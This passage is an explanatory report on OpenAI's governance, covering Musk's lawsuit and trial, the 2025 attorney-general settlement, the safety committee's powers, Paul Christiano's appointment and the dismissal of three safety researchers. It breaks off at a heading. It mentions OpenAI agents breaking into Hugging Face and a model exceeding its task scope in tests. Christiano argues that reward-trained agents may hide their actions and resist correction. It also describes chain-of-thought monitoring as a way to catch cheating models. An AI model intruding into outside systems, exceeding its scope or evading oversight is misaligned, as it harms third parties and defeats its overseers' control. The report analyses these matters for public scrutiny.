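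Musk replied within minutes, telling them to do something on their own or continue as a nonprofit. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay, and ended with "Discussions are over." Money was his main leverage. OpenAI says he withheld funding during the negotiations and Reid Hoffman covered the shortfall.

Musk made a smaller demand in early October. According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever that Musk wanted them to commit to the nonprofit by giving him two more seats on its board, promising not to quit for a time and agreeing not to recruit its staff if they left. They considered this but never agreed.

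### Two accounts of his departure

Musk's lawyers told the court that he had insisted on an essentially philanthropic organisation while his co-founders secretly planned something else. Their best evidence is Brockman's private journal, which they obtained through the lawsuit. On 6 November 2017 Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp" (a public benefit corporation). He expected Musk's story to "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". He also wrote that it would be "morally bankrupt" to take the nonprofit from Musk and convert it without him.

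OpenAI responded by publishing longer extracts. In notes of a September call, Musk himself talks about moving from a nonprofit to a "B-corp or C-corp or something", with the nonprofit surviving "in some form". OpenAI says Brockman was worrying about a promise that he and Sutskever then decided not to make, and that Musk knew they preferred a for-profit.

The longer extracts seriously weaken the idea that Musk opposed a for-profit company in principle, but they are less helpful to OpenAI on the question of candour. In the same entry Brockman wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out", and OpenAI now concedes that its leaders privately considered removing Musk from the board. They decided against it, partly because Sutskever thought it would be morally wrong.

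Musk next proposed merging OpenAI into his car company, Tesla. On 31 January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google" and that its board was "very weak". The others did not want to work at Tesla, and he resigned in February. The public explanation was a possible conflict of interest with Tesla's AI work. OpenAI says that he left because he did not believe it could raise enough money, and that he told the staff to pursue whatever path to billions they could find.

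In March 2019 OpenAI created a subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit, that could take investors' money and pay them a limited return. OpenAI sent Musk the announcement in advance, and his only comment was that it should state explicitly that he had no financial interest in the new company. OpenAI says it offered him shares several times and that he declined. These exchanges later made it hard for him to argue that OpenAI had hidden the change.

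### The lawsuits

Musk founded xAI in March 2023 and first sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024. He dropped that case in June and filed a new one in federal court in August. By November he had expanded the complaint to 26 claims, added Zilis and xAI as plaintiffs, and added Microsoft as a defendant alongside OpenAI, Altman and Brockman.

He then asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to restrain OpenAI while the case was pending. Musk and xAI wanted OpenAI to stop its conversion to a for-profit and end any agreement that barred its investors from funding competitors. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), the judge refused every request. On competition, she noted that xAI had relied on three newspaper articles and could not produce a statement from any investor.

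She took the charity claim more seriously. According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, she wrote that whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust "remains a toss-up". She therefore declined to block OpenAI immediately, but thought the public interest justified an early trial on the question. In May 2025 she narrowed the case by dismissing the racketeering claims as inadequately pleaded, according to Midpage's *Musk v. Altman* (2025).

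### The offer of $97.4 billion

On 10 February 2025, while the judge was still considering that motion, Musk, xAI and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, including its control over the business. Altman declined on X and offered to buy Twitter for $9.74 billion instead. The board unanimously rejected the bid four days later. Taylor, its chair, said that OpenAI was not for sale and that Musk was trying to disrupt his competition.

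In an ordinary company, a bidder can bypass a hostile board by offering to buy shares directly from the shareholders, which is called a tender offer. If enough of them sell, the bidder gains the votes to replace the directors. OpenAI's nonprofit had no shareholders, so Musk needed its directors to accept his bid, and they could reject any price if they believed a sale would harm its charitable purpose.

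A high bid could still cause them trouble. OpenAI was then planning to free its business from the nonprofit's control and compensate the nonprofit with a stake in it. A charity that gives up assets has to receive fair value, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California can object if it doesn't. Fair value is hard to judge when the people running the charity also run the business that will benefit. An outside offer gives officials a figure to compare with the insiders' own. A month earlier, Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, had asked both attorneys general for an auction, and he presented the bid as a way to make sure the charity was properly compensated.

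The size of Musk's offer was awkward for OpenAI. Investors had valued the whole business at $157 billion in October 2024. The nonprofit eventually received 26% of it, which would have been worth about $41 billion at that valuation, less than half of Musk's offer. By January 2026, however, OpenAI valued the stake at roughly $130 billion, and the nonprofit had also kept control. In hindsight, the directors did better by refusing. Most of the gain came from the rise in the company's value, and I know of no evidence that Musk's bid raised the nonprofit's share.

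It is unclear whether Musk wanted the bid to succeed. His motion asked the court to bar the nonprofit from transferring "any material assets", which is what he was offering to buy. His lawyers also told the court that he would withdraw the offer if the board halted the conversion. OpenAI called the bid a sham and made it part of a countersuit against him.

### Why a donor could sue

Musk had given OpenAI about $38 million. Donors usually cannot sue over their gifts, so he argued that OpenAI had accepted his money in trust for a particular charitable purpose and then broken that trust. A person who sets up a charitable trust has a better claim to enforce its terms than someone who simply donates. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law most American states have adopted, expressly gives that person the right to sue. California has not adopted the code, but the judge still let Musk's claim proceed.

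Musk first had to show that a trust existed. The Decoder (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyers said his donations were unconditional. His case was also complicated by his having given the money through an intermediary, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) asked the judge to decide the charitable-trust claim in its favour without a trial. The claim went to trial anyway, which suggests that a large donor with a plausible story about conditions can get a hearing even without a formal trust document.

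Musk's former board seat was much less useful. California law allows a charity's serving directors to sue over a breach of charitable trust. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that a director who has already sued can continue after losing the seat. Musk had left the board six years before he first sued, and Zilis had left more than a year and a half before she joined the case. Directors who expect to challenge their colleagues in court therefore have reason to be cautious about resigning.

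Musk also tried to bring in California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as a fellow plaintiff. When he got no answer, he named Bonta as a defendant instead. In April 2025, Bonta declined to join the suit.

### The trial

The Friday before jury selection, the judge agreed to Musk's request to take only two of his claims to trial, Fortune (2026) reported. They were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, or keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else. Musk also accused Microsoft of helping OpenAI commit the breach. The judge left several competition claims for a later phase.

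Musk asked her to restore OpenAI's status as a nonprofit research organisation and to remove Altman and Brockman from their roles. He also sought up to $134 billion for OpenAI's charitable arm. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing CNBC, gave a higher figure of up to $180 billion in gains that OpenAI and Microsoft would have had to surrender.

None of these remedies would have given Musk a governance seat. Courts can remove people from office, but they rarely appoint the person who sued as the replacement. If the judge had removed Altman, the nonprofit's other directors would still have chosen his replacement on the board.

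The three-week trial in Oakland produced the testimony about the 2023 dismissal. On 18 May 2026, nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. Under the verdict form, they had to decide the time limit first and stop there if the claim was late. Fortune (2026) noted that they therefore did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure.

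International Business Times reported that the cut-off dates for the three counts were August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022. These dates are consistent with time limits of two and three years, counted back from Musk's federal complaint of August 2024 and, for Microsoft, from the expanded complaint of November 2024. Musk had to show that the harm came after those dates, or that he could not reasonably have discovered it sooner. OpenAI had told him in advance about the for-profit subsidiary it created in 2019, and in September 2020 he wrote on Twitter that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

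The jury was only advisory, because a judge decides claims like Musk's. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers adopted the jury's finding the same day and dismissed the claims. She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot.

Musk called the result a calendar technicality. Time limits on lawsuits are useful because memories fade and investors rely on arrangements nobody has challenged, but they make it hard to challenge a charity that changes in stages. OpenAI took on investors in 2019, tied itself more closely to Microsoft over the next few years and restructured in 2025. A donor who sued over the first step would have struggled to prove much harm, because the nonprofit was still in control and investors' returns were capped. By the time the harm was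 easier to prove, it was too late to sue over that first step.

Litigation is a poor way to win control of a lab, though it can uncover a great deal. Musk spent more than two years on the case, with money and lawyers that hardly any other critic could match, and got no order against OpenAI. But he obtained Brockman's journal and hours of sworn evidence from people who had refused for years to discuss these events in public. An ordinary employee or small donor would probably have run out of money long before that stage.

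### The appeal and the remaining claims

Musk immediately said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He could not yet do so, because a party normally has to wait until the whole case ends and his competition claims were still undecided. On 19 May he asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, which follows the case into August 2026, reports that she had not yet done so and that Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. xAI's appeal to the Ninth Circuit over the summer was in a different lawsuit, about trade secrets.

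After the verdict, Judge Gonzalez Rogers said an appeal might be an uphill battle because the timing was a question of fact, Miami Herald reported. Appeals courts are reluctant to overturn findings of fact. The jury's advisory role could matter a little. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, told Bloomberg Law in *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that advisory verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court. The appeals judges would review Gonzalez Rogers's own conclusions.

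The rest of the case concerns competition law. Musk and xAI say that OpenAI and Microsoft shut out competitors through exclusive dealings and pressure on investors. In June the judge expressed doubts about these claims, given the "fierce competition" in AI, but asked for fuller arguments before ruling. In July she appointed a mediator, R. David Proctor, to try to settle everything, including OpenAI's countersuit for unfair competition and interference with its business. Musk and xAI denied OpenAI's main allegations in August.

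### A competitor's motives

OpenAI maintains that Musk wants to slow down a competitor. Its lead trial lawyer, Bill Savitt, called the case an attempt to sabotage a competitor. A fair amount of evidence supports this view. Musk first sued 11 months after starting xAI, which then became a plaintiff and a bidder. His request for an injunction would have made it easier for xAI to raise money. His concern for public purposes also seems selective, since xAI gave up its own public-benefit status in 2024, as CNBC later reported.

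Musk replies that he was defending the charity. After the verdict he wrote that it created "a precedent to loot charities" and would damage charitable giving in America. He had also asked for any damages to go to OpenAI's nonprofit, so he could not be accused of suing for the money. But winning could still have helped his competing company, xAI, because OpenAI could have lost its two top executives and its business could have owed the nonprofit a crippling sum.

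Musk's motive for suing does not affect whether OpenAI's leaders misused a charity's assets. Twelve former OpenAI employees, who had no competing company to promote, asked in April 2025 to file a brief arguing that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit roots. Musk's motive matters much more to whether he should have been in charge. The emails from 2017 are fairly damning on that question, because they show he was willing to accept a for-profit OpenAI as long as he controlled it at the start. On the last day of testimony, the judge called the entire trial "a giant irony."

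Musk's interests also made him a weak champion for the nonprofit, because every demand he made on its behalf could be read as an attempt to help xAI. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had no rival company to help, were already negotiating with OpenAI over the same restructuring. In October 2025 they got binding conditions from it without a trial.

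## OpenAI's safety committee: shaped by attorneys general, joined by a critic

Most of OpenAI's critics could not go to court to stop its nonprofit from giving up control of the business, but either attorney general could, so the critics spent 2024 and 2025 trying to persuade the two officials to step in. The resulting settlement left the nonprofit in charge and protected the power of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) to hold back a model. Paul Christiano, who thinks the AI industry is running unacceptable risks, joined the committee in September 2026.

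### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would turn its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, which would run the whole business. The nonprofit would keep some shares, hire its own staff and do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science, but it would no longer choose the company's directors or have a say over safety. *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from the campaign group Not For Private Gain, noted that the attorneys general would also lose most of their influence, because their authority over OpenAI came from a charity's control of the company.

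Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had begun a review that October, after news of the plan came out. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), she hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. She represents the beneficiaries of charities, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

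### What the critics wanted

Not For Private Gain began as an open letter to both attorneys general in April 2025. Page Hedley, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, helped organise it. Other former employees, law professors and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton signed it. The signatories argued that the nonprofit existed to make sure AGI was safe and benefited everyone, and that controlling the company was its main way of doing so. They said no price for that control could be fair, because the nonprofit could not do its job without it, however much money it had. They asked the attorneys general to question OpenAI about the plan, stop the plan, and keep the nonprofit in control under an independent board.

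Twelve former employees made a similar argument to a judge, rather than to the attorneys general, in a brief they asked to file in Musk's lawsuit that month. They described from their own experience how OpenAI's leaders had called nonprofit control essential and used it to recruit people who worried about AI. Some of the twelve also signed the open letter.

EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 California charities and community groups, was more concerned with the nonprofit's assets. It asked Bonta to value them and have them transferred to a charity independent of OpenAI. A large enough payment would have met much of this demand, but it would not have addressed what Not For Private Gain wanted.

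In its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, the consumer group Public Citizen urged the attorneys general to reject even OpenAI's revised plan, which offered the nonprofit a stake worth $100 billion. The group argued that OpenAI had clearly been operating as a for-profit business since at least November 2023, whatever control the nonprofit held on paper.

OpenAI gave up the original plan on 5 May 2025 and promised that the nonprofit would stay in control. It said it had listened to civic leaders and to the two attorneys general. Jennings's office credited the officials' "engagement and prompting". The attorneys general probably deserve most of the credit, since they were the ones who could have blocked the deal. The campaigners supplied arguments and publicity, and it is hard to know how far the officials would have gone without them.

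### Subpoenas to the critics

OpenAI was fighting Musk in court throughout this period, so it could demand documents from outsiders by subpoena. In 2025 it sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofit groups that had criticised it, including the San Francisco Foundation, The Midas Project and Encode, a small organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. In October, Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, wrote that a sheriff's deputy had brought a subpoena to his home. OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees.

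Jason Kwon, by then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, publicly explained that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's request for an injunction, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the groups opposing it and whether Musk was behind any of them. Encode and The Midas Project said they had received no money from him.

OpenAI had a fair reason to ask Encode about Musk, since Encode had chosen to take part in the case. That doesn't explain why OpenAI needed messages to legislators about a state AI safety bill, which was not at issue in the lawsuit. The subpoenas were also expensive and worrying for groups with a handful of staff. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great", and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so. The subpoenas did not stop the campaign, and a month later Calvin was one of the four people who signed Not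 For Private Gain's assessment of the settlement.

### What OpenAI agreed to

The October 2025 settlement has two parts, a statement of no objection from Delaware and a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025). Not For Private Gain counted 20 concessions in them. Bonta, the California Attorney General, told Fortune (2025) that in return his office would not oppose the restructuring in court.

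The Foundation holds a special class of shares that gives it the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors, and the power to remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to issue more of those shares, create other shares that carry votes for directors, change its stated mission or sell itself. But the Foundation's directors may give up the special shares, and with them the Foundation's control.

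The Foundation shares its power to remove directors with the company's other investors. Not For Private Gain found in the company's charter that a two-thirds shareholder vote can also dismiss a director, although the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation owns 26% of the company, so if every share carried one vote and the Foundation opposed a removal, about nine-tenths of the remaining shares would have to support it. This makes the shareholders' power hard to use today, but it would be easier to use if the Foundation's stake shrank.

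On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than a public benefit corporation's usual duty to balance interests. A director who votes to delay a model over a safety concern has a complete answer to an investor who objects. The rule is less useful against a director who wants to release the model, because that director can argue that the mission is to benefit humanity and people benefit from using the model. Not For Private Gain also criticized the rule for not expressly covering subjects such as lobbying, where profit and the mission may also conflict.

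### The committee's powers

OpenAI cannot move the SSC from the Foundation's board to the company's. The committee oversees how OpenAI and the businesses it controls handle safety and security when they develop and release models. It can require changes, including halting a release, even if the model has passed OpenAI's own risk tests. The memorandum also required a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions.

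The committee already had these powers. The settlement made them harder to take away by requiring OpenAI to notify California before any material change to the committee's authority.

It is less clear what the committee has to approve. The memorandum refers to a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed on 15 September 2024, and to OpenAI's "current practice" before the restructuring. The resolution was not public when Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to publish it in November 2025. The committee can plainly stop a release. It may also be able to stop a training run, since it oversees model development, but neither Delaware's summary nor the memorandum expressly mentions that power. Neither document expressly mentions models used only inside OpenAI. Some of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened before or outside any public release.

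The committee's chair must be a Foundation director who is not on the company's board. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has held the post since 2024. He may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the information its directors regularly get, plus any additional safety information they receive.

### Keeping the two boards apart

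In October 2025, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. Both states therefore asked OpenAI to add a second such director by 28 October 2026, a year after the restructuring closed.

One more director does little to separate the two boards. The states also required directors who sit on both boards to take yearly training in the duties of each role. The company's chief compliance officer gives the training with outside lawyers, so an employee of the business helps teach the Foundation's directors to put the charity first.

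Not For Private Gain considered these dual roles one of the settlement's main weaknesses, because the Foundation's power to hire and fire would mean little if most of its directors felt loyal to the company first. The group also pointed to a financial conflict. The Foundation will receive extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which could make its directors more reluctant to slow the company down.

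### How the states can enforce it

OpenAI agreed that the San Francisco Superior Court would settle any dispute over the California memorandum. Neither side can end the agreement alone. Members of a Foundation committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior people from the company must be available every quarter. The Foundation also has to give the office 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control at the company, a change to its mission, a reduction in the Foundation's special rights or a move out of California. The office can hire experts to study such a change at the Foundation's expense.

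The notice period gives the state time to sue, but no veto. OpenAI must also give Delaware advance notice of significant changes in governance. Both attorneys general keep their ordinary power to enforce the duties of a charity's directors. Not For Private Gain argued that this power would, in principle, cover a committee that released a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

Such a case would be hard to prove because the state would need to know what the committee had seen and why it decided as it did. The memorandum does not require the committee to record its reasons. Not For Private Gain asked the attorneys general to require a written explanation of each important decision when it is made. Staff, users and campaigners can't enforce the memorandum, because it applies only to OpenAI and the state.

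### What the campaigners made of it

Not For Private Gain concluded that the restructuring still ran against OpenAI's charitable mission but was a substantial improvement on the original plan. The nonprofit kept some control and ended up with a far larger stake than the roughly $30 billion reported in January 2025. It lost the right to govern any AGI that OpenAI builds, and its claim to all profits above a cap. OpenAI's published charter remained as a set of principles, including a promise to stop competing with another careful project that is close to building AGI and help it instead. The group did not think that promise was legally binding, because the charter is not part of the company's certificate of incorporation.

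Robert Weissman of Public Citizen was harsher. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board's dismissal of Altman in 2023 is a counterexample, although the staff and Microsoft reversed it in five days. Weissman's claim is better supported for the board that came afterwards.

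Not For Private Gain set five tests for the following year. To meet them, the directors would have to take their two roles seriously, and the Foundation would have to appoint a new independent director with relevant expertise and a chief executive other than Altman. The SSC would need full-time staff and expert advisers, since part-time directors could not realistically supervise thousands of employees on their own. OpenAI would also have to publish more, including the 2024 resolution on the committee's powers.

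### Two bankers, then a safety researcher

The directors who joined in July 2026 met none of these tests. David Vélez founded the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince runs the American bank BNY and was once chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs. The OpenAI Foundation praised their experience of leading large institutions through technological change. Both men took seats on both boards, so neither could count towards the separation the states had asked for. Dina saw the appointments as preparation for a stock market listing, which could come as early as 2027. A listing would probably make it more expensive to hold back a model, because a delay could lower the share price the same day.

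The OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's appointment on 9 September. He had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, working on how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. There he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgments of its answers, which made modern chatbots possible. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later worked for the US government on testing advanced models.

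Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the SSC, and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. The settlement guarantees observer rights only to the committee's chair, Kolter. The terms of Christiano's arrangement are not public.

He remains a senior technical adviser at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but will recuse himself there from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations, including those of other companies' models. The announcement lists no recusals from his work at OpenAI. The conflict is real because federal officials now review some advanced models before release. Altman said they had reviewed Astra, OpenAI's new flagship, under a voluntary scheme that can give them access for up to 30 days, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. His recusal means the government can no longer use one of its best-qualified people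 for model evaluations, a job that few can do.

Christiano was also one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a role he gave up in 2024 when he joined the government. Neither he nor the Foundation mentioned it when he joined OpenAI's board. OpenAI's lawyers had emphasized Toner's indirect connections to Anthropic, and Christiano's was more direct because he had helped govern the company. His trusteeship carried no financial stake and ended more than two years before he joined the board, so it hardly disqualifies him, but it was worth disclosing alongside the rest of his career.

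### Why Christiano joined

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control, after which most people could die, at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He said the figures expressed his beliefs and did not come from a precise model.

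Christiano's argument starts with AI systems that do AI research. OpenAI has predicted that it might be able to automate such research fully within 18 months, while Christiano thinks it could take from several months to several years. Once the research is automated, each improvement in AI would produce more and better automated researchers, which would find the next improvement faster. The evidence is uncertain, he wrote, but this loop might be strong enough to overcome shortages of computing power and the growing difficulty of new discoveries. If so, six months of it could bring more progress in algorithms than the field has made in nearly a decade.

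The second part concerns how companies train AI agents by rewarding them for success. An agent trained this way may learn to pursue the reward, or something closely related to it, over following instructions. It could then have reasons to hide what it is doing and resist correction. Researchers used to discuss this mainly as a theoretical possibility, but Christiano thinks public evidence from recent incidents has changed that. Very fast progress would make the problem harder to solve and leave less time to solve it.

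He believes only coordination within and between countries can make the risk acceptable. But he also thinks a single developer can do a good deal on its own by strengthening its safeguards, slowing down when necessary and sharing evidence with outsiders, and he gives this as his reason for taking the seat. He said joining was "not an endorsement or criticism" of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge AI developers by behaviour and results they can verify.

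### Did the appointment meet the settlement's condition?

By Delaware's account, OpenAI met the requirement seven weeks before the deadline. Jennings's office described the requirement as at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, who do not serve on the company's board. Kolter and Christiano both qualify, Christiano despite his observer role at the company.

The California text, which is more awkward, requires that "at least one current NFP director", in addition to the chair, serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year. If "current" means a director at the time of signing, OpenAI had to take one of its existing directors off the company's board, and a new director would not count. If it means anyone who is a director when the year is up, Christiano qualifies. The first reading is closer to the wording, but the second fits the purpose at least as well, since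 a new director with no history on the company's board is probably more independent than one who has just left it. Not For Private Gain used the second reading and recommended a new appointment.

The Foundation linked the appointment to its commitments to the two states but did not say the appointment fulfilled any particular one. Neither attorney general is known to have objected. The appointment passes the second of Not For Private Gain's tests more clearly than most people would have predicted a year earlier.

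### The committee's record in 2026

After OpenAI's own agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company made several decisions within or close to the committee's remit. The table separates what the company is known to have done from what is public about the committee.

| Date | What OpenAI did | What is public about the committee's part |
|---|---|---|
| August | Paused much of its model development for two weeks; restarted its largest training run on 28 August | Nothing |
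| 1–3 September | Gave GPT-6 Astra its highest cybersecurity risk rating, then began to release it with extra safeguards | It had the power to stop the release and evidently did not |
| 9 September | Christiano joined the committee | The Foundation announced his place on it |
| Late September | Halted training of some of its most advanced models | Nothing |
| 28 September | Confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra | Nothing |
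| 5 November | Introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work | Nothing |

Executives explained the August pause and the Astra release to the press. Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* quotes Amelia Glaese, the vice-president who oversees safety work, and Saachi Jain, another head of safety. They said OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experiments, and that Astra's new safeguards might sometimes interrupt legitimate work. The company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the internal rules that match a model's abilities to the safeguards it needs. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring added about 20% to OpenAI's computing costs.

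Astra should have been the clearest test of the committee. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the model "Critical" because, with suitable tools, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. No earlier OpenAI model had reached that level. The committee could have blocked the release even if the safeguards met the company's rules. Public information doesn't show whether it examined the evidence closely and was satisfied, demanded some of the safeguards, or approved what management put in front of it.

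Christiano had no vote on the Astra release, which began six days before his appointment. He was on the committee by the time OpenAI added the models GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna later that month, and when it stopped training some of its most advanced systems.

GPT-6.1 Astra was the first model that OpenAI is known to have shelved after he arrived. Kobie (2026) reported in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that the agent had not stayed within the scope of its tasks in tests. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quoted the company's explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". In a statement to CNBC that appears in Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, Jain, again speaking for OpenAI, said the company wanted its models to be safe inside the company too, but had "an extremely high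 bar" for those it gave to users.

Her wording allows OpenAI to set a lower standard for internal use, so its researchers could keep using a model that the company would not sell. That may be reasonable for a tool that occasionally exceeds its instructions under close supervision. It is also close to the situation that worries Christiano most, in which a developer uses powerful AI internally to build the next version. A committee that can only block public releases could do little about that. Whether the SSC can do more depends on the unpublished 2024 resolution and the contract between the Foundation and the company.

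Kolter has said little about how the committee has used its powers. He told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could ask the company to delay a release until safeguards were in place. He would not say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. According to a TechCrunch report retold in Ukrainian in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), the committee has the final say on releases such as Astra, but by September 2026 Kolter had not spoken publicly about the year's security incidents. OpenAI did not answer the reporter's question about his views.

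Neither Kolter nor Christiano is known to have commented publicly on OpenAI's safety decisions, or dissented from any of them, between the start of October and early December. Either could have dissented without the public knowing, since OpenAI does not have to publish its board's minutes.

### What a critic's seat can change

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra 19 days after Christiano joined the committee, which had no publicly known record of stopping anything. Management would very likely have held the model back whoever sat on the committee. The company had paused much of its development in August, before he arrived, and had good reasons of its own to be careful. It was under investigation after the Hugging Face attack, and Altman had just endorsed a call from Anthropic's executives to slow down.

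Christiano's expertise is a better reason to expect some influence. A director with no technical background has to accept management's account of whether a test was adequate, and much of the 2023 dispute was about directors who could not trust the information they received. Christiano knows how such tests work and where they tend to fail. Executives who expect his questions may prepare more carefully for a meeting, or not bring a weak case at all. This kind of influence rarely shows up in recorded votes, so outsiders could not tell whether a committee that never formally blocks a release is very effective or entirely passive.

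He can also resign. OpenAI has benefited from his name, so his resignation would hurt it more than if he had never joined, especially with a stock market listing ahead. But he can do this only once, and the threat works best if management believes he would carry it out over a particular decision. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether he has told management what that decision might be.

Several facts support the view that Christiano lends credibility without having power. When the SSC took its present form in September 2024, its members were Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. If those four are still on it, Christiano has one vote in five. The board above the committee can remove him, and almost everyone else on that board also serves the company. The California memorandum requires notice of changes to the committee's authority but not to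 its membership, apart from the rule about its chair.

Christiano's appointment was good publicity for OpenAI. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) reported that it came in a week when the company faced questions about agents that had broken into outside systems, and just after an Anthropic researcher had resigned in protest at the industry's direction. The Italian site TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI nomina Paul Christiano nel comitato sicurezza modelli* called it partly a signal to the outside world. The Foundation described Christiano as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are good enough. He tried to limit the publicity benefit by refusing to endorse the company's practices, but far more people have probably seen the headline than his statement.

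One critic at the top may also make little difference to how thousands of people work. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company and published an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October. He argued that OpenAI's habit of fixing problems as they appear would fail with autonomous agents, and that the company needed overlapping safeguards like those at nuclear plants and airports. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he blamed the culture more than any missing rule. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reported that he said he should have stayed to fight for a change in thinking, but found it nearly impossible at the speed OpenAI was moving. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

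On the evidence so far, the seat has legal power over releases, but how much it has over everything that comes before them is uncertain. The committee's lack of a visible record is weak evidence that it is powerless, but OpenAI can't expect credit for decisions that outsiders can't see. OpenAI could resolve much of the doubt by publishing the 2024 resolution and, after each major release, a short account of what the committee asked for and whether it got it. Trade secrets and security details would have to stay out, but a list of conditions would seldom reveal either. Christiano's own standard, that outsiders should judge OpenAI by what they can verify, also supports publishing this information.

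The committee may also get information from sources other than management. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, as thezvi described in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. In October Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote directly to the committee in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

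## OpenAI's fired safety researchers and their appeal to its safety committee

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around 1 October 2026, the day the Wall Street Journal broke the news, and accused them of mishandling sensitive information. None of the three had held a governance seat at the company, and they wrote to its safety committee after they were dismissed. The researchers call the accusation a pretext and believe OpenAI wanted to get rid of people who argued about safety and worked closely with outsiders.

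### What the three were working on

Many AI models write out their working before they answer, and developers can read this "chain of thought" for signs that a model is cheating or planning something it shouldn't. Monitorability is how well such checks work. A model designed to do more of its thinking internally might be more capable, but developers would have less to read. Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 position paper, with Wang among the co-authors, that called the chain of thought a fragile opportunity for AI safety.

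At OpenAI, Korbak studied why monitorability had dropped in models of Astra's class. He was also the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI had allowed to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Balesni helped with OpenAI's side of that investigation and was trying to get competitors to promise not to build models that nobody could monitor. Wang co-led the work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety research can keep up. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition that popularized the term that summer.

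All three had spoken out publicly before they were dismissed, and the commentator Zvi collected some of their posts. Balesni had written that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak had said he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", but very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI evidently tolerated a lot of public criticism from its safety staff, at least until September.

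### The leak investigation

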